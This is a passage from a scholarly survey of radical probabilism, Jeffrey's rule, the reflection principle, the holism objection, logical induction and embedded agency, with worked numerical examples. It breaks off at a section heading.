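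The difference between the two principles matters here because she is deciding today whether to listen, while the right-hand side of the inequality values each act by her later credences. To use the inequality she must accept reflection, which means agreeing today that if she comes to have the credences q, then q gives the right odds. The woman who thinks she is worse than useless with voices has the martingale property, but she expects to name the right actor only 40% of the time after listening, so she should answer before listening and take her expected $5.

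Paul Graves extended Good's theorem to Jeffrey's rule in 1989, and the following year Skyrms showed that reflection is enough whatever form the update takes. The other assumptions are Good's. Listening must cost nothing, the same acts must be available afterwards, the woman must choose by expected utility when the time comes, and her decision to listen must not be evidence about the states. In Newcomb's problem, the last assumption fails under Jeffrey's formula. If she could look into the second box before choosing, she would take both boxes whatever she saw, and the predictor would very probably have foreseen this and left the second box empty. Looking would have a desirability of about 11,000, against 990,000 for taking one box unseen, so a person who followed the formula would pay a large sum not to look.

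### Drugs and forgetting

Reflection sounds reasonable for someone about to examine a slide, but absurd for someone about to take a drug that distorts her beliefs. In David Christensen's 1991 example, a drug makes people almost certain that they can fly. Suppose a woman learns that it was in her coffee and will take effect within the hour. Her credence that she will be able to fly, given that she will soon have a credence of .99 in it, should stay close to zero. She therefore violates both reflection and the martingale property. A bookmaker can buy a $1 ticket on her flying from her for one cent, sell it back to her in an hour for 99 cents, and keep the difference.

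Christensen compared this to a married couple who share their money but disagree about the probability of rain. A bookmaker can guarantee that the couple loses money by buying a betting ticket from one spouse and selling it to the other at a higher price. Nobody concludes that either spouse is irrational or that each should adopt the other's credence. The woman's credences before and after taking the drug differ in the same way, so the bets reveal that difference but don't show that her present credence is at fault.

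William Talbott's example, from the same year, involves only ordinary forgetting. On the evening of 15 March 1989, he was certain that he had eaten spaghetti for dinner. He also knew that a year later he would have forgotten, and would estimate the probability from how often he ate spaghetti, at perhaps one in ten. That estimate would be sensible for someone who didn't remember, but it would have been foolish for him to adopt it that evening.

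In 2003 Frank Arntzenius described a stranger case, in which nobody forgets anything. Guardians toss a fair coin and send a traveller to Shangri-La by the mountains if it lands heads, or by the sea if it lands tails. If she goes by the sea, they will replace her memories of the journey with memories of the mountains when she arrives. The coin lands heads, and she is certain of this while she crosses the mountains. Once she arrives she still remembers the mountains, correctly, but she would seem to remember them in either case, so her credence in heads falls to .5. She knew during the journey that this would happen, but she had no reason then to defer to her later credence.

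The usual reply, which Skyrms favoured, is that reflection applies only to changes that the person regards as learning. The woman doesn't think of the drug as a way of finding out whether she can fly, and Talbott didn't expect to learn about his dinner by forgetting it. The traveller loses information on arrival too, because she can no longer infer from her memories of mountains which road she took.

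This seems right, but it can make the principle empty. If "learning" just means a change for which reflection holds, then reflection holds for learning by definition. In 2014 Huttegger gave "learning" a more independent meaning. He assumed that a learning experience never foreseeably leads a person to make worse decisions, whatever decisions she may face, and derived a martingale principle from this for cases with finitely many possibilities. This is a natural test, and the woman in the drug case can see that she will make worse decisions about rooftops. But she applies the test with her present credences, so it can't show her that she is wrong to trust the tea leaves. Reflection requires a person's present opinions to fit her opinion of her own future judgment, and she can restore the fit by revising either.

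### Changes of desire

Jeffrey treated desire similarly in "Preference among Preferences" (1974). In his theory, people rank propositions, and "I prefer abstaining to smoking" is a proposition, so people can have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may prefer smoking to abstaining and still wish that he preferred abstaining. The following illustrative figures show that these preferences are consistent.

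| What he will prefer tomorrow, and do | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer smoking, and smoke | .80 | 2 |
| Prefer smoking, and abstain | .17 | 0 |
| Prefer abstaining, and abstain | .02 | 5 |
| Prefer abstaining, and smoke | .01 | 0 |

For the smoker, smoking has a desirability of about 2.0 and abstaining about 0.5, because he will very probably suffer if he abstains. But preferring to smoke has a desirability of about 1.6, and preferring to abstain about 3.3. He would welcome the news that his preference had changed, but he can't change it just by ranking the new preference highly.

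A preference can also change because a belief does. Suppose a seaside holiday is worth 10 to someone if it is warm and 2 if it is cold, while a city holiday is worth 7 in any weather. If she gives warm weather a probability of .5, the seaside is worth 6, so she prefers the city. If a forecast raises that probability to .8, the seaside is worth 8.4 and her preference reverses, even though the value she places on each holiday in each kind of weather hasn't changed.

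In *The kinematics of belief and desire* (2007), Bradley rejected the view, held by many economists and philosophers, that preferences change only in response to new information while basic desires stay fixed. He treated a change of preference as Jeffrey had treated a change of belief, as a matter of judgment and making up one's mind, and then asked how the change should affect everything else the person cares about. His models use an invariance condition on conditional preferences, which plays the same role as rigidity does for belief.

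A man has to choose between stew and curry at a canteen that doesn't list its ingredients. He thinks he is equally likely to have either, and that the stew contains meat with probability .75 and the curry with probability .25. At first he doesn't care about meat as such, and assigns a desirability of 0 both to eating a meal with meat and to eating one without. After thinking about it for a while, without learning any new fact, he changes these to –4 for a meal with meat and 4 for one without.

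| | With meat | Without meat | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stew, before | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Curry, before | –3 | –1 | –1.5 |
| Stew, after | –3 | 7 | –.5 |
| Curry, after | –7 | 3 | .5 |

If he knew that both dishes contained meat, or that neither did, he would prefer the stew by 4 points, before and after. That is the invariant part. His overall preference reverses, because the stew is more likely to contain meat. When the probabilities stay the same, the rule for any proposition X and partition E₁, …, Eₙ is

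des_new(X) = Σᵢ P(Eᵢ|X) × [des_old(X and Eᵢ) – des_old(Eᵢ) + des_new(Eᵢ)]

The term des_old(X and Eᵢ) – des_old(Eᵢ) measures how much desirability X adds given Eᵢ, and the rule keeps it fixed. As with rigidity, whether this is reasonable has to be judged case by case. If the man's scruples concern lamb more than chicken, and the stew is usually lamb, "with meat" is too coarse and he needs a finer partition.

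Desire has no obvious counterpart to reflection. Suppose the man had known on Monday that by Tuesday he would prefer curry to stew for Wednesday's lunch. If he held a voucher for curry, he would pay on Monday to exchange it for stew, and pay again on Tuesday to exchange it back. The bookmaker makes the same trade with the woman in the drug case, but few people would say it proves that the man should have wanted curry on Monday. A person defers to her later credences when she expects them to be based on more information, but a later taste need not be better informed than an earlier one.

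### Does anything go?

Critics have said that radical probabilism leaves too much to the individual. If coherence is the only requirement, any coherent set of opinions seems acceptable, however weird.

Jeffrey answered in 1983 that people can't adopt opinions gratuitously, even if they want to. He thought they form the opinions that strike them as right, and usually suspend judgment when they have no basis for one. He compared this to dress. No law forbids wearing chain mail on city buses, but few passengers do, because people wear what seems comfortable and suitable to them.

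He added that coherence constrains a person's probabilities more than it seems to, once she has made a few ordinary judgments. Her probabilities for a list of propositions must add up to her estimate of how many are true, which he called de Finetti's law of small numbers. Suppose she learns that exactly three of the ten light bulbs in a box are faulty, and thinks each bulb is equally likely to be one of the three. Her credence that any given bulb is faulty must then be .3. She doesn't have to assume that the bulbs are independent, or to have had any earlier credence about them.

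The comparison with dress explains why subjectivists don't expect chaos, but it gives them little ground for criticizing the one passenger who does wear chain mail. A person may believe in an elaborate conspiracy, interpret every piece of evidence to fit it, and remain coherent throughout. He didn't adopt his opinions gratuitously either, since they seem right to him.

In *Radical Probabilism Revisited*, written for a session in Jeffrey's memory, the philosopher Lyle Zynda argued that Jeffrey's position can meet two main challenges. The first is that it is inconsistent to call probabilities subjective and also call some probability judgments better than others. The second is that decision theory, as Jeffrey conceived it, has no normative import.

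The charge of inconsistency looks answerable. Someone who treats the histopathologist as an expert can express this within the theory by setting her own credence that a tumour is benign, given that the histopathologist's credence is r, equal to r. This is reflection with another person in place of one's later self. She can then say that the histopathologist's judgments are better than her own, and she can have reasons for saying so, such as a long record of diagnoses that later tests confirmed. Her trust is a credence that another person might not share, but an opinion can be subjective in that sense without implying that all opinions are equally good. She can't give the conspiracy theorist an argument that he must accept regardless of his other beliefs, and Jeffrey didn't claim to supply one. He wrote that inquirers judge reasonableness among themselves, and that if their opinions differ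 too widely they will get nowhere.

Whether coherence has normative force depends on whether it is a kind of consistency, as Jeffrey thought. If it is, it binds people as logic does, by showing them that they can't keep everything they have said. Suppose the woman waiting for her parcel realizes that a strike would rule out any delivery. Her credences of .3 and .8 in two incompatible propositions now add up to 1.1, so she must change at least one of them. Coherence doesn't determine which, so she has to decide by thinking about couriers.

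## The objection from background beliefs, 1992 to the present

Jeffrey left what someone learns from a glance to her trained judgment. That judgment depends on her other beliefs, such as those about the light in the room. Philosophers call this dependence confirmational holism, and some have argued that Jeffrey's updating rule cannot represent it.

In *Confirmational Holism and Bayesian Epistemology* (1992), David Christensen argued that models based on Jeffrey's rule leave out an aspect of confirmation that any adequate holistic theory would include. He saw why the rule might appeal to holists, since it works with degrees of belief and doesn't require experience to make anything certain. Jonathan Weisberg developed Christensen's objection into a dilemma in his 2009 paper "Commutativity or Holism?"

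### A red bulb

Suppose a woman takes a jelly bean from a bag in which half the beans are red and half are white. The room has either an ordinary bulb or a red one, and under the red bulb white beans look red too. She thinks the probability that the bulb is red is .20, and that the type of bulb is independent of which bean she picked.

The bean looks red, and her credence that it is red rises from .50 to 5/6, or about .83. Then someone tells her that the bulb was red. Her credence should go back to .50, because the bean would have looked red whatever its colour.

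But suppose that she responded to the look by applying Jeffrey's rule to the partition "red" and "white".

| | Before the look | After the look |
|---|---|---|
| Red bean, red bulb | .10 | .167 |
| White bean, red bulb | .10 | .033 |
| Red bean, ordinary bulb | .40 | .667 |
| White bean, ordinary bulb | .40 | .133 |

When she learns that the bulb was red and conditionalizes on that, her credence in a red bean stays at .83 (.167/.200).

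Different figures would not change the result. Let R be the proposition that the bean is red and L the proposition that the bulb is red. If R and L are independent at first, P_old(L|R) and P_old(L|not-R) both equal P_old(L). Rigidity preserves both conditional probabilities, so they are still equal after the update. R and L therefore remain independent, and P_new(R|L) = P_new(R).

### The dilemma about order

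If she hears about the bulb before she looks, she knows that any bean will look red, so looking gives her no information and her credence stays at .50. If she looks first and uses the rule as above, she ends up at .83.

We can remove the difference by requiring the look to multiply her odds on "red" by the same factor in both orders. If the factor is always 5, she becomes 83% confident that the bean is red even when she already knows about the red bulb. If it is always 1, she can't learn a bean's colour by looking at it under a bulb that is probably ordinary. Weisberg's dilemma, which relies on Wagner's theorem about order and Bayes factors, is that such a rule can ignore order or respect background beliefs, but not both.

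The argument has five premises:

- Before looking, she regards the colour of the bean and the colour of the bulb as independent.
- The look changes her credences by Jeffrey's rule, applied to "red" and "white".
- The later news bears directly only on the bulb.
- After that news, her credence in "red" should return to .50.
- The order of the look and the news should not matter.

The first four are inconsistent even without the fifth, which the dilemma adds.

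Lange's defence of order dependence does not work here because the look and the news really do swap order, unlike the two glances at his raven. In both orders the woman remembers the same look and knows the same fact about the bulb, so it is hard to see why her probability should be .83 in one case and .50 in the other. Wagner's point that the same experience can have different Bayes factors helps more, since it explains why the look has a factor of 5:1 for someone who thinks the bulb is probably ordinary and 1:1 for someone who knows it is red. But it doesn't lower the woman's probability from .83 if she looked first.

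### A finer partition

Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, rejected the premise about the partition and replied that Weisberg had applied Jeffrey's rule where rigidity clearly fails. In the jelly bean case, the woman's probability for a red bulb, given that the bean is white, is .20 before she looks but should be 1 afterwards, since a white bean can look red only under a red bulb.

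She can use the four combinations of bean and bulb as her partition instead. How the bean looks rules out a white bean under an ordinary bulb and does not favour any of the other three combinations. Rescaling gives 2/3 to a red bean under an ordinary bulb and 1/6 to each colour of bean under a red one. Her credence in a red bean is again 5/6, but her credence in a red bulb has risen from 1/5 to 1/3. If she then learns that the bulb was red, her credence in a red bean falls to 1/2.

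The order no longer matters either, because the look rules out the same combination whenever it happens. Its Bayes factors for the four combinations are constant, but its effect on her credence in the colour depends on what she believes about the bulb. In this example, then, her updating can be both independent of order and sensitive to background beliefs, although Weisberg's dilemma was supposed to show that she had to choose between them.

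Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, gave a different defence of Jeffrey's rule. In his version of the paradox, Sophia's credence that a sock is red rises from .1 to .9 when she looks at it, and should fall back to .1 when she learns that the lighting makes every sock look red. Huber considered what follows if the look directly changes only her credence about the colour. Unless she already had a view about why her credence rose, she would have no idea whether the cause was sight, testimony, clairvoyance or a lapse of rationality. News about the lighting would then give her no reason to change her mind. If the news should lower her credence, either she already thought colour and lighting were related, or her partition has to include the lighting. Huber concluded that the paradox may limit where Jeffrey's rule applies but doesn't show that the rule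 is invalid.

This seems logically correct, but it makes the rule much harder to use. A tinted window, a coloured sugar coating or tired eyes could also cast doubt on the look. If the woman allows for ten such factors, each either present or absent, her partition has 2,048 members, and she must supply a new probability for every one.

### Doubts about how things look

A classical Bayesian might tell her to conditionalize on "the bean looks red". In this example, that gives the same result as the finer partition, because the bean looks red in exactly the three combinations that remain. Colour and bulb, which were independent, become dependent after the update. Rigidity allows this because neither is now a member of the partition.

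But Gallow (2014) argues in *How to learn from theory-dependent evidence; or commutativity and holism* that this only moves the problem. Suppose someone may have slipped the woman a drug that makes her a bad judge of how things look to her. She has no prior reason to connect the drug with how this bean will look. If she conditionalizes on "the bean looks red" and then learns about the drug, she remains certain that it looks red. She could have conditionalized on "the bean appears to look red" instead, but a holist can describe a drug that undermines that too.

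C. I. Lewis, who held that appearances are certain, would have rejected the argument's first step. Gallow accepted that someone may take this view, and claimed only that conditionalization and Jeffrey's rule, as they stand, are both incompatible with holism. The objection therefore gives the classical view no advantage, since a classical Bayesian can escape it only by accepting the foundation of certainty that Jeffrey rejected.

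### Gallow's rule

Gallow proposed that the evidence an experience supplies can depend on which background theory is true. In his example, Sabeen sees a cube that is equally likely to be red or green. She is 90% sure that the lighting is normal and 10% sure that it is trick lighting, under which a cube of either colour is equally likely to appear red or green. The cube appears red. If the lighting is normal, her evidence is that the cube is red, but if it is trick lighting, she has no evidence about the cube's colour.

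If the theories T₁, …, Tₙ form a partition and Eᵢ is the evidence that she has if Tᵢ is true, Gallow's rule is

P_new(A) = Σᵢ P_old(A|Tᵢ and Eᵢ) × P_old(Tᵢ)

Sabeen's credence that the cube is red rises to (1 × .9) + (.5 × .1) = .95. When she later learns that the lighting was a trick, her credence returns to .50.

If Sabeen instead conditionalized on "if the lighting is normal, the cube is red", her credence in trick lighting would rise from .10 to about .18, even though a red appearance was no more likely under trick lighting than under normal lighting. If the cube looked green, conditionalizing on "if the lighting is normal, the cube is green" would raise her credence by the same amount. A bookmaker could therefore charge her $99 before she looked for a ticket that pays $110 if the lighting is normal, then buy it back for $90 afterwards, whichever colour she saw. Gallow also showed that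 the standard two-stage Dutch book for conditionalization doesn't work against his own rule. It requires an experience that would make Sabeen certain that the lighting was normal and the cube green, and no experience in the example does that.

In its simple form, Gallow's rule can't change the probabilities of the background theories. In the jelly bean example, it gives a credence of .90 in "red" and leaves the probability of the red bulb at .20, even though a red look was twice as likely under the red bulb. Gallow therefore added a factor for each theory, based on evidence that she has according to at least two theories. On both bulb theories, her evidence is that the bean looks red, which had an overall probability of .60. Its probability was .50 under the ordinary bulb and 1 under the red bulb, so the probabilities of the two theories are multiplied by .50/.60 and 1/.60 and become 2/3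 and 1/3. The credence in a red bean is then 5/6, as before. A theory on which she has taken the drug doesn't imply that she has this evidence, so this comparison doesn't change its probability.

The order of the evidence can affect the simple rule's results as well. To avoid this, Gallow has the person return to her initial credences each time and apply the rule to all her theory-dependent evidence at once. She then has to keep those initial credences and a record of every relevant experience, whereas with Jeffrey's rule she can start from her current credences.

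Huber pointed out that both versions are instances of Jeffrey's rule. For Sabeen, the partition consists of "normal lighting and red", "normal lighting and green" and "trick lighting", with new probabilities of .9, 0 and .1. Gallow in effect showed how to calculate the inputs in this kind of case, which partly answers Levi's complaint. But someone still has to judge what evidence the experience supplied according to each theory, and Gallow deliberately took no position on how to do that.

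### Changes in conditional belief

Sabeen's look could also change a conditional credence directly. In 2005 Bradley offered a rule for such changes, called Adams conditioning after the philosopher Ernest Adams. Suppose that a person's credence in B given A changes, but her credence in A does not. If her credences conditional on "A and B", "A and not-B" and "not-A" also stay the same, then

P_new(X) = P_old(A) × [P_new(B|A) × P_old(X|A and B) + P_new(not-B|A) × P_old(X|A and not-B)] + P_old(X and not-A)

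Suppose Sabeen sees the cube only dimly, and her credence that it is red, given normal lighting, rises from .5 to .9. Her overall credence in "red" becomes (.9 × .9) + (.1 × .5) = .86, and it falls to .50 if she learns that the lighting was a trick. If the conditional credence had risen to 1, her overall credence would have been .95, the value Gallow's rule gives. The same formula gives Private Judy Benjamin's new credences, with "north" as A and "east" as B.

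Neither conditionalizing on the colour nor applying Jeffrey's rule to "red" and "green" gives these results. Jeffrey's rule does give them if the partition has the three members named in the formula, but the person needs only a new probability for B given A, not new unconditional probabilities. Adams conditioning would be wrong for the jelly bean, because it holds fixed her credence in the red bulb, which the red look should raise. So someone has to work out what the look bears on before choosing a formula.

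### Updating without certain evidence

On the classical view, a person conditionalizes on E if and only if E is true. Schwarz, in *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence*, calls this unrealistic because real agents are not perfectly sensitive to any such aspect of the world.

Isaacs and Russell dropped the assumption in *Updating Without Evidence* (2022, final version 2023). They considered plans that specify what to believe in each possible state of the world, and allowed for people making mistakes in carrying them out. The best plan is the one that a person can expect to bring her credences closest to the truth if she tries to follow it, taking into account the mistakes she might make.

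In one example, a woman is waiting in a café for an old friend. The next person through the door is equally likely to be her friend or a stranger who looks similar. She always recognizes her friend, but half the time she mistakes the stranger for her friend, and she can't detect the mistake by introspection. She might plan to become certain that it is her friend when it is, and to keep her credence at 1/2 when it is the stranger. But half the time when the stranger came in, she would follow the wrong part of the plan and become certain that the stranger was her friend.

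| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| Her friend comes in, and she takes the person for her friend | .50 |
| A stranger comes in, and she takes the person for her friend | .25 |
| A stranger comes in, and she takes the person for a stranger | .25 |

When she takes the person for her friend, she is right two thirds of the time. The best plan is therefore to have a credence of 2/3 when it is her friend and to be certain when it is a stranger. If her friend walks in, her credence should rise from 1/2 to 2/3 without her becoming certain of anything about who it is. Conditionalizing on a proposition about who came in would not produce that change.

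Sometimes the best plan does involve certainty. Someone glances at an unmarked clock whose single pointer has twelve possible positions, and she is equally likely to judge the position correctly, one step too low or one step too high. Her best plan is to conditionalize on the pointer's being within one step of its actual position. Isaacs and Russell derive evidence of this kind from the person's ability to tell positions apart, whereas the classical view starts with a proposition she has learned.

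Their method also works for the jelly bean. Suppose that whenever a bean looks red, the woman guesses that it is a red bean under an ordinary bulb. She does this in three of the four combinations, which had prior probabilities of .40, .10 and .10. Her best plan for when she makes this guess is to give them credences of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, as on the finer partition. If she then learns that the bulb is red, her credence that the bean is red falls to 1/2, as it should. She needs no proposition about how the bean looked, and Isaacs and Russell add that she need not actually have made a guess. The guess can be a device for calculating, much like virtual evidence.

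She does need probabilities for her own mistakes, and to assign them she needs some idea of what might cause those mistakes. Which plan is best can also depend on the measure of accuracy. In another of their examples, a woman's brother has a 90% chance of getting into music school if he wins a competition. She is so invested in his success that her credence that he will get in can only be 0, .5 or 1. Under the Brier score, which squares the distance between a credence and the truth, her expected error after he wins is .10 if she becomes certain that he will get in and .25 if she stays at .5. The logarithmic score makes certainty in a falsehood infinitely bad, so under that score she should stay at .5.

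### Where the objection leaves Jeffrey

The objection does refute one way of using probability kinematics, which is to apply it to "red" and "white" while planning to change one's mind about the colour if the bulb turns out to be red. Radical probabilism already excludes that combination. Suppose the woman has credence .83 that the bean is red and .20 that the bulb was red, and will learn tomorrow which bulb it was. She plans to drop to .50 for a red bean if the bulb was red and stay at .83 otherwise. Her expected credence tomorrow is (.20 × .50) + (.80 × .83), or about .77, which is lower than her credence today. She therefore violates the martingale property, and a bookmaker can exploit her. On the finer partition, her expected credence is (1/3 × 1/2) + (2/3 × 1) = 5/6, the same as her credence today.

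A woman who has never heard of coloured bulbs can't include them in her partition, and no bookmaker who knows only what she knows could predict that she will change her mind. When she finds out about the bulb, neither conditionalization nor Jeffrey's rule will take her from .83 to .50. Radical probabilism lets her reconsider what she learned by looking and adopt .50 without following a rule. But it would also count her as coherent if she heard about the bulb, saw no connection with the bean and stayed at .83. A holist would want to say she had made a mistake. Jeffrey could say so too, but he would have to appeal to what people with experience of coloured light have learned about judging colours, because the laws of probability permit either response.

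## Logical induction and embedded agency: updating by thinking, 2016–2026

A woman who learns that a red bulb lit her jelly bean can use her years of seeing things in coloured light to decide how much to lower her credence that the bean is red. Jeffrey was content to leave such decisions to experience and training, but someone building a reasoning program has to give it a procedure for making them. The program also needs credences about calculations it hasn't finished, whereas Jeffrey and Garber had described a physicist's credences only before and after a derivation.

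In 2016, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, published such a procedure in *Logical Induction*. Their algorithm assigns probabilities to the sentences of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises them every day without end. The sentences can be about unproved conjectures, the outputs of long computations, or the algorithm's own probabilities.

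*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the problem with an obvious alternative, which is to start with a probability for every mathematical sentence and conditionalize on each theorem when someone proves it. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no computable procedure can consistently classify every sentence of arithmetic as true or false. For a similar reason, no computable assignment of probabilities fits everything that the axioms imply. So a program that starts from a computable assignment has ruled out the truth from the beginning. As it conditionalizes on more theorems, its probabilities swing wildly instead of approaching reasonable values.

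### Sentences priced like shares

In logical induction, each sentence has a share that, like Jeffrey's tickets on life on Mars, pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the algorithm posts prices at which anyone may buy or sell. A price of 75 cents on day n means the algorithm's credence in the sentence that day is .75.

A second program, the deductive process, proves theorems. On any day it has a finite list of proved sentences, and it never removes one. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The goal is for a sentence's price to be high before the deductive process proves it, or low before the process refutes it.

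Each trader is also a program, which takes the day number n and the history of prices and calculates how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. A trader is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has by then spent $5 on ten shares worth $10. Its profit grows by 50 cents every day after that, without limit. The most it could have lost was $4.50, on day 9, before the proof ruled out the sentence being false.

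To define exploitation in general, Garrabrant and colleagues use worlds, which are assignments of "true" or "false" to every sentence. On day n, a world counts if it agrees with the theorems proved so far and respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". A world in which 1 + 1 = 3 counts until the deductive process excludes it. A trader exploits the market if its possible net worths, taken over all days and all the worlds that count on each day, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader exploits it.

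A trader can exploit a market without buying shares in any provable sentence. Suppose that neither A nor B is provable, but "A or B" is. If a share of A costs 20 cents and a share of B costs 30, ten of each cost $5. Once the deductive process proves "A or B", the twenty shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world, even though the process will never settle which of them pay.

The criterion weakens the Dutch book arguments of Ramsey and de Finetti. Under those arguments, the woman who would sell a ticket on the 1,000th digit of pi for 10 cents was incoherent because she hadn't computed the digit. Hacking had asked for a weaker standard in 1967, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe their approach as close to his in spirit. A trader with a thousand digits of pi written into its program can make only a limited amount of money from a logical inductor whose prices don't yet reflect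 them. To make unlimited money, it would need an endless pattern that it can compute efficiently.

### Finding the prices

The prices must leave the traders nothing to exploit, but what the traders buy depends on the prices. Suppose one trader buys 10 × (.70 – p) shares of a sentence when its price is p dollars, and another buys 30 × (.30 – p), where a negative number means selling. At 40 cents, the first buys three shares and the second sells three, so their orders cancel.

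Prices are harder to set for sentences that refer to their own price, such as "my price today is below 50 cents". If the price is 49 cents, the sentence is true and a trader should buy it. At 50 cents or more, it is false and a trader should sell. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would trade at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require every trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so a trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must do nothing at some price in between.

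The price can't be exactly 50 cents every day, because each day's sentence would then be false and a trader could earn 50 cents a day by selling it. According to MIRI, the prices get extremely close to 50 cents, and no polynomial-time method can predict the pattern in which they fall above or below it.

The full algorithm works through a list of all efficient traders, taking more of them into account each day. It combines their orders into those of a single "supertrader", limiting their total losses, and looks for prices at which the supertrader buys and sells nothing. These prices are a fixed point because the resulting trades give no reason to change them. If one trader on the list gained without limit, the supertrader would too, since the others' limited losses couldn't cancel the gain. But the supertrader makes no trades at these prices, so it can't gain, and therefore no trader on the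 list can gain without limit.

### Running ahead of the proofs

The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a speculator could buy at 40 and sell at 60 infinitely many times, and the logical induction criterion forbids unlimited gains even by a trader with no guaranteed profit on any given day. For Skyrms and Zabell, a coherent person only had to be certain that her credences would settle down, whereas the criterion ensures that the prices actually do.

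The prices also satisfy the laws of probability in the limit, though they may violate them on any particular day. Suppose the prices settled at 30 and 40 cents for two sentences that the deductive process had shown to be incompatible, and at 80 cents for "one or the other is true". A trader could sell the 80-cent share, buy the other two, and make 10 cents a day.

Many simpler procedures reach the right probabilities in the limit. For example, a program could give every sentence a probability of 0 and change this to 1 when the sentence is proved. A logical inductor is more useful because it can learn a pattern long before the proofs arrive. Suppose a computer program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, nobody can prove this in general, and the program takes 2ⁿ days to run on input n. Let the nth sentence be "The program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n." Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of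 the nth sentence on day n approaches $1. Otherwise a trader could keep buying these sentences at a discount, waiting until each one pays before buying another. If the market has learned the pattern by day 40, it prices the 40th sentence near $1 about three billion years before the program finishes running on input 40.

They compare this to G. H. Hardy's experience with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced mathematical claims without proofs. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before checking it.

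If no efficient program can predict certain remote digits of pi, a logical inductor's price for "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents for those digits. Savage had asked for such probabilities in 1967. Logical inductors also become calibrated, so about 80% of the sentences priced near 80 cents turn out to be true. Demski's 2020 essay *Radical Probabilism* gives the betting argument for this. If nine tenths of those sentences were true, a trader could bet on them at 85:15 and profit in the long run, at some risk along the way. The histopathologist who found that ninety of her hundred doubtful tumours were malignant had reason to change how she read slides, and a logical inductor makes this kind of correction automatically.

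A logical inductor also learns to trust its future probabilities more than its present ones. This property is weaker than van Fraassen's reflection principle, which can't hold for every sentence. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its own price tomorrow is below 50 cents. Given a price of 40 cents tomorrow, the sentence is certainly true, so its probability should be 1, but reflection would make it .40. *Radical Probabilism* accepts the logical induction paper's case against unrestricted reflection but still uses the principle for simplicity.

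### The cost

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "a theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account". It uses resources inefficiently, and their proofs give little information about how long it takes to learn anything. The logical induction criterion permits any prices for the first million days, because a trader can gain only a finite amount in that time. The algorithm would run faster with a smaller class of traders, but it would miss more patterns.

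In its announcement, *New paper* (2016), MIRI hoped the algorithm would lead to practical methods. It compared the algorithm to Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction either, but MIRI credited it with leading to ensemble methods, which combine many predictors and work well in practice.

The algorithm doesn't select which computations to run, so it can't help Savage's gambler decide whether a digit of pi is worth computing. It also can't become certain of a general claim just by checking more and more of its instances. The philosopher Haim Gaifman had proposed that ability as a standard for good reasoning, but no computable method can meet it and also be coherent in the limit.

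*Logical Induction* mentions Jeffrey and Garber's 1983 suggestion that solving the problem of logical omniscience would help with the problem of old evidence. Garrabrant and colleagues say it is unclear whether their own work does. The physicist working on Mercury's orbit could now have a credence in "my theory implies the advance" at every stage of her calculation, which she lacked on Garber's account. But her credence in the theory would not necessarily rise by the right amount.

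### Agents inside the world

Logical uncertainty is one of several problems that Demski and Garrabrant grouped under the name "embedded agency" in work that first appeared online in 2018. They introduce it with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, and his mind is large enough to hold every game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives in the world that she is trying to change. Demski and Garrabrant list four features of agents like her:

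- They have no well-defined channels for input and output.
- They are smaller than their environment.
- They can reason about themselves and improve themselves.
- They consist of parts like those of the environment.

The standard theory of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment consistent with its observations so far. It gives an environment whose program is ℓ bits long a weight of 2^–ℓ, so a 20-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 30-bit one. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is not computable, so none of the environments it considers can contain it.

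*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that when an AIXI agent shares a world with another AIXI agent, its environment is no longer computable. The true environment is then missing from the agent's hypotheses, so results that assume it is included don't apply.

That assumption is realizability, which requires the true hypothesis to have positive probability at the start. Emmy can't count on it, because a detailed model of the world would include a detailed model of her, and that wouldn't fit inside her head. Even a vast memory might not help. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who has to map a road while its builders look at each map and build the road somewhere else. Two rock-paper-scissors players who try to predict and beat each other are in a similar position.

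In game theory, the players avoid this problem by choosing each move with probability 1/3. "Reflective oracles", which other MIRI researchers introduced in 2015, extend this approach to agents that learn. The oracles answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle, and give random answers where a definite one would cause a contradiction. Agents that use them can assign some probability to each other's true behaviour, but these agents still need unlimited computing power and know everything their beliefs imply.

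Emmy's knowledge of herself causes trouble when she has to choose. Suppose she can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If she is certain that she will take the $10, the conditional probability of any result given that she takes the $5 is 0/0. Spohn found the same difficulty at the end of deliberation. Demski and Garrabrant also describe a worse difficulty, for a program that looks for proofs about the results of its actions. The program takes the $5 if it can prove a sentence of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y", with x greater than y. Otherwise it takes the $10.

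Let S be the sentence with x = 5 and y = 0. If the program found a proof of S, it would take the $5. The claim that it took the $10 would then be false, and since a conditional with a false first part counts as true in logic, S would be true. So a proof of S would make S true, and the program can prove this. By Löb's theorem, if the program can prove that a proof of S would make S true, it can prove S itself. Given enough time, it therefore finds the proof and takes the $5, and more thinking doesn't help because the reasoning contains no mistake.

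### Demski's case for Jeffrey

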